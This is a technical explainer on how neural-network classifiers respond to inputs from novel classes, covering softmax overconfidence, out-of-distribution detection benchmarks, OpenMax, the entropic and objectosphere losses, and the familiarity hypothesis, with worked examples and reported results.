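# How learned concepts extrapolate to inputs from classes a model was never trained on

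## Known classes, new classes and three ways a network can respond

A neural network classifier learns a fixed set of categories, called known classes, from labelled examples and assigns every later input to one of them. In use, it also receives inputs from novel classes, which are categories with no examples in the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs of animals may receive a photograph of a car. The network still gives an answer, often a confident one, and this has led researchers to study how it processes such inputs. Some measure the network's output, and others measure the internal activations that produce it. These measurements can disagree because of how a classifier converts activations into output.

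### From an input to a probability

Each layer of a network transforms the numbers that come from the layer before. The layer just before the output holds the feature vector, written z, a list of numbers that loosely record how strongly various learned patterns are present. The length of this vector, the feature norm, measures how strongly the network responds overall. The output layer then computes one raw score per known class, the logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Finally the softmax function turns the logits s₁ to s_K of the K known classes into probabilities:

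pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

The exponentials in softmax are all positive, and the denominator sums them over the known classes only. The probabilities of the known classes therefore add up to one for any input, leaving no probability for "none of these". With three classes, the top probability cannot fall below a third. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) attribute the trouble with unknown objects to this closed design. In one of their examples, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball. Adding an "other" class helps only with the kinds of unknown objects the designers thought to collect, since nobody can train on them all.

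The exponential in the softmax tends to make the probabilities uneven even for a novel input, because a lead of three logits makes one class twenty times as probable as another. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. Bendale and Boult concluded that a threshold on the top probability rejects uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes.

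### Kinds of novelty

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It can belong to a novel class, which is called semantic shift, or it can belong to a known class but look different from the training examples, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats these as separate axes and gives the example of a driving system that has learned to recognize cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift for this system, and a car at night is a covariate shift.

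The system should reject the bicycle, because no available label is correct for it, but should still call the car a car. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, likewise counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognize the dog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions an exception in medical imaging, where designers may want a model to refuse any input that differs from its training data, even if it belongs to a known class.

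Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. Yang and colleagues start from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. They define covariate shift as a change in P(X) alone, and semantic shift as a change in P(Y) that also changes P(X). Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the probability of a label given the input, while P(X) stays fixed. That definition fits a new class poorly, because adding a class such as bicycles also adds new images and so changes P(X). In an experiment, the network may therefore be responding to some incidental change in the images rather than to the new class.

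Researchers also grade novelty as near or far. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near novelty has only semantic shift, while far novelty also has an obvious covariate shift. By that rule, pictures of clothing are near novelty for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the two datasets have a similar background style.

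For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found label meaning too ambiguous for sorting the novel datasets, so they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. They put iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, in the far group. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), lists it as near. A result for "near" or "far" novelty therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets were used.

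### Measuring detection

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from novel ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs from outside the training distribution, which in most of the literature are inputs from novel classes. Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem studied under different conventions. Work on open-set recognition usually splits the classes of a single dataset into known and novel, and discourages extra training data. Work on OOD detection usually draws its novel inputs from a second dataset, allows extra training data, and covers a wider range of tasks.

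Where the new classes come from affects what a result can show. A second dataset differs from the first in source and style as well as classes, so a detector may succeed on style alone. Zhang and colleagues left out two popular test sets because visible artefacts made detection trivial. Splitting one dataset into known and new classes isolates the change of class much better, but usually leaves few classes on either side.

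The standard measure for both tasks is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector treats a low top probability as a sign of novelty. Two known inputs get top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, and two novel ones get 0.95 and 0.40. Of the four possible pairs of one known and one novel input, the detector orders three correctly. It fails on the known input at 0.90 and the novel one at 0.95, so its AUROC is 0.75.

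Top softmax probability is a poor measure of how sure one should be, but it ranks inputs by novelty fairly well. AUROC depends only on that ranking. The noise that received 91% confidence in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment was still detectable with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for softmax confidence across common image benchmarks.

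Near novelty is usually harder to detect than far novelty. For a standard ImageNet-1K network, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on near datasets and 0.85 on far ones, using the network's top probability as the score. But the order reversed for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, where the same score reached 0.80 on near novelty and 0.78 on far. The far figure for CIFAR-100 also depends heavily on the detector. *OODD* (2025), which adds a dictionary that changes during testing, raised it to 0.94, while the next best method in its comparison reached 0.82.

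### Assimilation, weak activation and new structure

An AUROC measures how well a score separates novel inputs from known ones, but not how the network represents the novel inputs. There are three broad possibilities. In assimilation, the network represents a novel input much like a known class. In weak or diffuse activation, the input activates few learned features strongly, so no known class fits well. In new structure, inputs from a novel class cluster together in feature space, apart from the known classes and from other novel classes.

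A toy network with four features and three known classes, A, B and C, illustrates the differences. Class A has a weight of 1 on the first feature, class B on the second and class C on the third. All other weights are 0, so the logits equal the first three features and the fourth has no effect on them.

| Feature vector | Feature norm | Logits (A, B, C) | Top probability | Response, if the input is novel |
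|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0, 0) | 4.12 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | Assimilation to class A |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 | Weak activation |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 4.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | Strong, in a direction that no class reads |

The vector (4, 1, 0, 0) gives class A a probability of 0.94. This answer is correct if the input belongs to A, but if the input comes from a novel class, no detector that uses only these four numbers could distinguish it from a member of A.

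Pearce and colleagues split such a response into strength, which is the feature norm, and familiarity, which they measure by the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of the best-fitting class. Both affect the output. For example, if (4, 1, 0, 0) shrinks to a tenth of its length and keeps its direction, the top probability drops from 0.94 to 0.41. In the networks they trained, novel inputs tended to produce shorter feature vectors, unusual combinations of features, or both. Their explanation is that training turns a deep network into a filter for whatever distinguishes the training classes from one another, and a novel input is unlikely to contain this in the usual combination.

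The vectors (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both give a top probability of 0.33, the lowest possible with three classes, although the second vector is ten times as long as the first. The fourth feature has a weight of zero for every class, so it doesn't affect the logits. The logits of the two vectors differ by 0.2 for all three classes, and this shared difference cancels out when softmax divides by the sum. Someone who saw only the outputs therefore couldn't tell weak activation from possible new structure.

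Real networks have many feature directions that do not affect their output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of ResNet-50, a widely used image network that maps 2,048 features to 1,000 ImageNet logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space therefore leave every logit unchanged, and one more shifts all the logits equally, which does not change the softmax probabilities. Scores computed from the logits, such as top probability and the energy score, do not change when the features move in a direction that leaves the logits unchanged. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, call this a "classifier-null blind spot".

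A long feature vector in an unread direction is not evidence that the network has formed a concept of the new thing. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training does not change the network's behaviour along directions that leave the output unchanged, so that behaviour still comes from the random starting weights. They find this useful for detecting far novelty because training has not fitted these directions to the known classes. But a detector can use a difference that doesn't correspond to any concept. Known classes also vary in the unread directions, and Peng and colleagues found that classes with few training examples often vary there more than common ones, so a rare known class could look novel.

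The output and features for a single input can also suggest different responses. In the toy network, (2, 0, 0, 4) gives class A a probability of 0.79, which looks like assimilation, but by far the largest feature is the one that contributes to no class's score. A response is assimilation in the full sense only if the novel input's features also lie among those of the known class.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on one of five image datasets and used the other four as novel material. A score from the softmax output reached a mean AUROC of 0.88. They then fitted a density model to the training feature vectors, which gives a low value to any point far from the known clusters. This reached 0.93. The gain of about 0.04 measures the information in the features that the softmax score missed. They attributed the remaining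 shortfall of 0.07 from a perfect AUROC of 1 to overlap between novel and known inputs in feature space. On CIFAR-100, the shortfall was 0.175.

By this estimate, more failures came from assimilation in the features than from the softmax layer, though a density model that fitted the features poorly would inflate the share of overlap. The overlap nearly vanished in a second network that was trained first on ImageNet and then on one of five specialized datasets. That comparison was easy because the datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which have little in common. Still, the result suggests that assimilation depends on how rich the learned features are and is not a fixed property of classifiers.

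New structure is the hardest of the three responses to establish because a single input can never show it. One vector at (0, 0, 0, 4) might be an accident. If twenty pictures of zebras all land close to that point, the network represents them as similar, even though it has no zebra class. An experimenter also has to test more than one novel class. If pictures of sofas land there too, the network has a single region for unfamiliar things rather than a separate one for zebras. Testing for new structure therefore means measuring distances between many feature vectors, within each novel class and between classes.

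The question applies to agents as well as classifiers, because a learned goal is also a concept, and an agent has to apply it to objects and situations absent from its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses its title term for the remedy, which is to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the narrow setting of its training to a wider one.

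## Letters shown to a network trained on digits

How a classifier handles novel classes is easiest to see in a small network that reads handwritten digits. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it characters from other scripts. Their network, LeNet++, reduces each image to a feature vector of two numbers, so the images can be plotted as points in a plane to show where the novel inputs fall among the ten digits.

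### Where the unknown characters land

In the plot, each digit forms a lobe that extends from the origin in its own direction. The main novel inputs were 10,032 handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Dhamija and colleagues report "quite an overlap" between these characters and the digits, and high softmax scores for most of the characters.

The Devanagari characters produced a weaker response than digits on average, which Dhamija and colleagues called the default response in their conference talk. The feature norm averaged 32.3 for Devanagari and 94.9 for test digits. The output was also slightly less one-sided for Devanagari, with an average entropy of 0.318, compared with 0.015 for digits. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. Ten equal probabilities would give ln 10, or about 2.30, while 0.318 is close to the entropy of a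 90–10 split between two digits.

A network can still give a confident output when its features shrink to a third of their length. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to the logits), a lead of 15 logits shrinks to 5, which still makes the top class about 150 times as probable as the next.

The experiment is limited because the network represents each input with only two numbers. In a plane with ten digit lobes, every direction affects the output layer, so a strong response to a novel character almost always favours some digit. The network can treat the character as a digit or respond weakly to it, but it has hardly any room to represent it in a new way.

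Dhamija and colleagues plotted the softmax scores but gave no average. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported averages for a different digit classifier, which had three fully connected layers. Its top probability averaged 86% on handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, the same as on digits it misclassified, and 92% on printed letters from the notMNIST collection. Most correctly classified digits scored higher still, with an AUROC of 0.96 against the handwritten characters and 0.85 against the printed letters.

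A threshold on the network's top probability gives an estimate of how many Devanagari characters overlapped with digits, which was not counted directly. Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold to let through a given share of the characters and measured the share of digits that the network still accepted and labeled correctly. That share was 90.1% when 10% of the characters passed, 7.8% when 1% passed, and zero when 0.1% passed.

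The network was therefore more confident on about a hundred characters than on roughly nine in ten real digits. These few characters are the clearest cases of assimilation. For most of the others, its confidence was high but lower than for a typical digit.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) compared earlier findings on feature norms and saw no consistent pattern. Some networks give unknown inputs shorter feature vectors than known ones, others give them longer vectors, and the range of lengths can vary from class to class within one network.

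### OpenMax: a new output for a finished network

An earlier remedy left the trained network alone and replaced its softmax layer. Bendale and Boult called the replacement OpenMax. It works with the whole list of logits for an image, which they call the activation vector, and it takes four steps:

1. Pass the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each class, average their logit vectors to get the mean activation vector.
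2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the mean of its class, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve turns any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and reduce each logit according to the image's outlier probability for that class. The reduction weakens further down the ranking.
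4. Add up what was removed and use the sum as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. Apply softmax to all the logits, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

Suppose an image has logits of 10, 4 and 1 for three classes. Plain softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.997. If the image lies far from that class's mean, OpenMax might keep 30% of the first logit and 90% of the second. The logits become 3, 3.6 and 1, and the 7.4 removed becomes the logit for "unknown", which then has a probability of 0.96.

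OpenMax compares all the logits because known classes tend to produce a recognizable pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. An unrelated image that scores highly as a hammerhead usually lacks the rest of this pattern. An unfamiliar species of shark may have nearly all of it, and Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to mistake such close variants for known classes.

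OpenMax was tested on an ImageNet classifier with 80,000 images. 50,000 came from known classes, 15,000 came from 360 novel classes, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns built to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network.

Later assessments were less favorable. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz and colleagues, again including Boult, judge that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) points out that no method applied to a finished network can separate known and unknown inputs that already overlap in feature space. The Devanagari characters that landed among the digits overlap with them in this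 way.

### Two losses that train on examples of unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues tried to change the features themselves. They added handwritten Latin letters to the training data as "known unknowns", which are examples from classes that the network should reject. Devanagari stayed out of training. The network kept its ten outputs, and a new loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, treated digits and letters differently. With K known classes and softmax probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropic open-set loss is:

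J_E(x) = −log p_c, if x belongs to known class c

J_E(x) = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K), if x is a known unknown

The first line is the ordinary classification loss. The second line is smallest when all K probabilities are equal, and for ten digits that minimum is 2.30. If the network instead gives a letter a probability of 0.91 for one digit and 0.01 for each of the others, the loss is 4.15, so training pushes the network towards equal probabilities for letters.

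In a network without bias terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and so gives exactly this uniform output. The entropic loss therefore tends to shorten the features of unknowns, but it does not force them to zero. A long vector in a direction that no class reads, like (0, 0, 0, 4) in the toy network of the previous section, would satisfy it equally well. The objectosphere loss removes this freedom by adding a term for the feature norm ‖z‖:

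J_O(x) = J_E(x) + λ · max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)², if x belongs to a known class

J_O(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ‖z‖², if x is a known unknown

A digit adds to the loss if its features are shorter than ξ, the minimum norm for known classes, and a letter adds to it if its features have nonzero length. The number λ sets the weight of this term. Dhamija and colleagues proved that, without bias terms, adding it gives the loss for a known unknown a single minimum, at z = 0.

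Both losses changed the response to Devanagari, although no Devanagari character appeared in training. The feature norm averaged 50.1 for digits and 1.5 for Devanagari with the entropic loss, and 76.8 and 2.2 with the objectosphere loss. The entropy for Devanagari rose to about 2.0, close to the maximum of 2.30. The table shows the share of digits that each network accepted and labelled correctly at a threshold that let through 1% of the unknowns.

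| Training | Devanagari | Printed letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 7.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Letters as an extra "other" class | 75.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Letters with the entropic loss | 95.8% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Letters with the objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Devanagari is the most informative column, because the printed letters belong to the same alphabet as the training letters and every network handled the photographs easily. Most of the gain over the "other" class came from the entropic loss, and Dhamija and colleagues note that from some random starting weights it matched or beat the objectosphere loss.

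The gains were much smaller on photographs. A ResNet-18 learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100's broader categories as known unknowns and the other half as the test. At the same 1% threshold, the share of correctly accepted known images rose from 23.4% with plain training to 35.0% with the entropic loss and 36.0% with the objectosphere loss. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature norm raised the objectosphere figure to 43.3%. When the unknowns were photographs of house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than plain training, at 42.8% compared with 46.0%.

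### Digits that look like letters

Some handwritten digits look like letters, so a loss that reduces the magnitude of letters' features can also reduce the magnitude of those digits' features. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) named this effect magnitude collapse in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on digits, with the letters a to m as known unknowns, and kept n to z for testing. The training letters include i and l, which resemble a 1, and g, which resembles a 9.

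The losses explain the effect. Suppose that half the images of a plain vertical stroke are 1s and half are the letter l, with nothing to distinguish them. The entropic loss is then lowest when the network gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.55 and each other digit 0.05, which is the average of the two targets. The logit for 1 has to exceed the others by only 2.4 to produce these probabilities. A short feature vector is enough for that, so real 1s end up near the origin with the letters.

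The objectosphere loss and outlier exposure (a close equivalent of the entropic loss), the two losses that shrink features, moved the features of both 1 and 9 towards the origin. Their effect on classification was less uniform. The table shows the share of each digit that the networks accepted and labelled correctly. Each range covers five ways of scoring novelty, with the threshold set on separate validation data.

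| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% | 86.7–97.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 58.1–88.7% | 93.6–95.3% | 97.7–99.6% |
| Extra "other" class | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% | 95.2–99.5% |

Digit 1 lost a lot, but digit 9 did better than with plain training, even though its features also shrank. A shorter feature vector therefore does not always mean that the network rejects the digit. The network may still distinguish a 9 from a g by the vector's direction or remaining length.

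The same problem appeared in photographs when the known unknowns were closely related to the known classes. The hardest of three ImageNet tests divided several families of related classes into known classes, known unknowns and unknowns. For networks trained with the losses that shrink features, a known class's average feature norm accounted for up to 38% of the variation in how often the network accepted and correctly labelled images of that class. Plain accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 85.7% to 84.6% with outlier exposure and to 84.9% with the objectosphere loss.

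### Training first, scoring second

As an alternative, van den Bergh and colleagues recommend training an ordinary classifier with one extra output for all the known unknowns, then computing a novelty score from its logits and features. PostMax and GHOST were the scores that did best on the ImageNet tests. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature norm, and GHOST divides it by how far the features deviate from those typical of the predicted class.

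The extra output prevents the collapse because the network must now give a confident answer for letters too. One of eleven outputs is guaranteed a probability of 0.99 only if its logit exceeds each of the others by about 6.9. A logit is the product of the length of the feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Training usually keeps the weights small and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the feature vector has to be long. A letter therefore gets a long vector pointing towards "other" instead of one near the origin.

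The next table gives the area under the curve of correctly accepted known images against accepted unknowns, in percent. This area cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. On the first test, the network trained only on known classes had an accuracy of 77.4%, which left little room for improvement. The tests are in order of increasing similarity between the known classes and the known unknowns.

| Training | Novelty score | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
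|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | Top probability | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| Known classes only | Best of five | 77.1 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| Objectosphere loss | Top probability | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 |
| Objectosphere loss | Best of five | 78.0 | 68.4 | 78.3 |
| Extra class | Top probability | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Extra class | Best of five | 78.2 | 72.2 | 79.7 |

The two-stage method came first on all three tests, but much of its advantage comes from using a better scoring rule. On the second test, it beat the baseline by 7.3 points, while a better scoring rule alone, with no unknowns in training, beat it by 4.2. OpenMax was not among the best scoring rules. On the network trained with known classes only, its results differed from the baseline by +0.9, +1.4 and −0.2 points on the three tests.

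The ranking also depends on the measure. When one threshold was fixed in advance and every test image, known or unknown, counted equally, the best accuracy with the extra class was 79.7% on the second test. A network trained only on known classes reached 80.0% with GHOST.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found earlier that outlier exposure works best when the training unknowns closely resemble the real ones, and that such data are hard to find at large scale. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the data alone cannot explain the decline, because the extra-class network learned from the same data and did not show the same decline.

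This is persuasive for the better scores, but with the top probability as the score, the extra-class network also fell slightly below the baseline on the third test. With one of the five scores, it kept only 67.0% of the 1s. An extra output keeps the features long, but it can't separate a 1 from an l that looks the same.

The problem is barely visible in small tests. One test used four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes, with fifty CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns for training and fifty for testing. All three methods of training on known unknowns scored 5.8 or 5.9 points above the baseline. The known unknowns in this test looked little like the known classes.

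### What the network learns from the letters

Without any letters in training, the digit network's feature vectors for Devanagari characters were about a third as long as for digits, and its answers were mostly confident. With letters and either of the new losses, they were less than a thirtieth as long. The network learned this second response from examples, so the choice of examples limits which unfamiliar inputs it covers. Dhamija and colleagues found that training with letters as the known unknowns protected the network against photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters. Photographs differ from digits in so many ways that a network can learn to reject them without learning what distinguishes digits from other pen strokes.

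Bisgin and colleagues found the same limit in the ImageNet tests, where most methods worked well on new images from the classes used as known unknowns but tended to do poorly on unknown classes absent from training. The weak response in these networks is therefore mostly a learned reaction to particular kinds of shape. It carries over to Devanagari because Devanagari shares many pen strokes with Latin letters, and to the digit 1 for the same reason.

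## Held-out object classes that activate fewer features

The digit network in the previous section learned to respond weakly to letters by training on examples of them. Classifiers trained only on known classes often respond weakly to novel objects too, even though their training data contain no examples to reject. In some networks, the difference between responses to known and novel objects is large enough to make a good novelty detector.

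### The largest logit as a novelty score

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could match methods designed specially for rejecting novel classes. They scored each image by its largest logit and took a low value as a sign of novelty. If z is the feature vector and w_k is the weight vector of known class k, the score is:

S(x) = max over k of (w_k · z)

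The top softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, while the largest logit also reflects the strength of the response. For example, logits of (12, 4, 4) and (8, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 0.999, but their largest logits are 12 and 8.

One test used six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as novel. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.677 for the top softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues raised it to 0.901 by training for longer and varying the training images more, and to 0.936 by scoring images by the largest logit instead. ARPL+CS, a specialized method that also trains on artificial confusing examples, rose from 0.910 to 0.939 with similar improvements in training. Across six small benchmarks, the average gap between the two improved systems was 0.0003.

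Most of the gain therefore came from training a better classifier. Across several small benchmarks and training methods, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for novel ones. But when *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared training methods on large datasets, the more accurate networks tended to be worse at detection.

Vaze and colleagues traced the connection to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. At the start of training on the six CIFAR-10 classes, known and novel images had vectors of similar length, but the vectors of known images then grew much more. Longer vectors lower the classification loss when the network's answer is right, because they increase the gap between the correct logit and the others. When the answer is doubtful, shorter vectors can lower the loss by making the logits for the wrong classes smaller.

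Their explanation is that novel images affect the network much as doubtful training images do. In a version with two features, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% and AUROC from 0.80 to 0.91 between the 15th and 200th passes through the training data.

Small benchmarks leave some doubt about what a network responds to. A classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might reject a bee because of its colours or background. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects novel classes by their similarity in meaning to the known ones. Its ImageNet part treats the ImageNet-1K classes as known and draws two sets of a thousand novel classes each from the larger ImageNet collection. Classes in the easy set are far from the known classes in a tree of word meanings, and those in the hard set are close. Three more parts cover bird species, car models and aircraft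 types, and measure similarity by attributes such as bill shape.

The table gives the AUROC of the largest logit and of ARPL+, a version of the specialized method without the artificial examples.

| Known classes | Largest logit, easy | Largest logit, hard | ARPL+, easy | ARPL+, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| Cars | 0.940 | 0.822 | 0.948 | 0.836 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
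| ImageNet-1K | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.740 |

Similarity mattered much more than the number of novel classes. On ImageNet, the hard set lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while increasing the number of randomly chosen novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that these novel sets overlap with ImageNet-1K by more than 40%, and a detector that correctly accepts an overlapping image is scored as wrong.

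### Missing features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the largest logit can be used to detect classes the network has never encountered mainly because it falls when familiar features are absent from the image, not because the network detects novel features.

A network trained on birds, boats and dogs might learn features that respond to feathers, hulls and fur. A picture of a sofa would activate few of these. A feature for armrests would not have helped classify the training images, so the network would not have learned one that could respond instead. The weighted sum for every class would then be low.

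Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a type of image network, on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the active features for images from those classes and from the four held-out ones. Images from the known classes averaged about 10 features with an activation above 1, and novel images averaged about 6. Novel images also had fewer active features at every other threshold except the very lowest. In a two-dimensional map of the feature vectors, the known classes formed six clusters away from the centre, and the novel images mostly lay in the centre. Such maps distort distances, so the counts are better evidence.

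The difference appears late in the network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measured the strongest activation at four depths of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The other six classes produced about the same activations as the known ones in the early layers, and different activations only in the later layers. This fits the hypothesis. The early layers respond to edges and textures, which novel objects share with known ones, but novel objects lack the more specific patterns that identify a class.

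### Blurring the object

Fewer active features could also mean that the novel images had plainer backgrounds. To find out which features depend on the object itself, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which each object is outlined. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. Because PASCAL is small, they added about 295,000 matching ImageNet photographs.

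They then replaced the object in each test image with a heavily blurred version and left the background sharp. If blurring lowered a feature's activation by more than 0.02 on average over the images of a class, they called it a presence feature for that class. If blurring raised the activation by more than 0.02, they called it an absence feature. Combining this distinction with the sign of the feature's weight for the class gives four types.

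| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises |

For the class "bird", a feature that responds to feathers and has a positive weight would be a positive presence feature. A feature that responds to smooth, empty surfaces might become active once the feathers disappear. If its weight is negative, it would count against "bird" and be a negative absence feature.

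If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the logit much as blurring does, mainly through positive presence and negative absence features. Dietterich and Guyer first checked this on image 838, whose maximum logit was the lowest of all the novel images. They compared each feature's contribution to the winning class's logit with its average contribution for known images of that class. Positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232 and negative absence features by 1.114. Negative presence features accounted for 0.130 and positive absence features for 0.050. Positive presence features made up 83% of the total for the four types.

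Image 838 is an extreme case, but the pattern held for the set of 857 novel images as a whole. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. For the images with the weakest signs of novelty, however, positive presence features contributed more to the logit than for an average known image. These images are closer to assimilation than to weak activation. A later section describes a case of complete overlap.

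The breakdown could miss some features because the four types come from known images only. A feature that responded to sofas but to nothing in the known classes would show no effect of blurring, so it would fit none of the types. The CIFAR-10 counts partly make up for this because they include every feature. If novel images had activated many features of their own, the counts would not have dropped so clearly. A few such features could still exist, though, and neither experiment tested for them.

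### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the largest logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class:

M(x) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the distance is the sum of their squared deviations from the class average, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 2 then adds 1 to the distance if the variance is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25. A large distance suggests that the input belongs to a novel class.

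The Mahalanobis distance weighs every feature the same way for all classes, while each logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its own class. If the absence of familiar features is the useful signal, the logit should do better. The table shows the AUROCs. DICE keeps only the 10% of weights with the largest positive average contributions.

| Known and novel classes | Largest logit | Top probability | DICE | Mahalanobis |
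|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K, easy | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K, hard | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

The Mahalanobis distance did far worse on every dataset, and worse than chance on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The result for DICE also fits the hypothesis. DICE discards all the negative weights and many small positive ones, yet performs similarly to the largest logit, so most of the signal must lie in the features that strongly support each class.

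*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) offers another reason why the Mahalanobis distance performs poorly. Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, a large image network, the distance grows with the norm of the feature vector for both known and novel images, so images with small norms seem close to the known classes. This detector can therefore miss a novel image that produces a weak response, even though the weak response lowers the image's largest logit.

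Müller and Hein correct the Mahalanobis distance by scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks, and the method beat the other detectors in their comparison. A poor statistical fit explains part of the plain Mahalanobis distance's failure, so that failure supports the hypothesis less than it seemed to.

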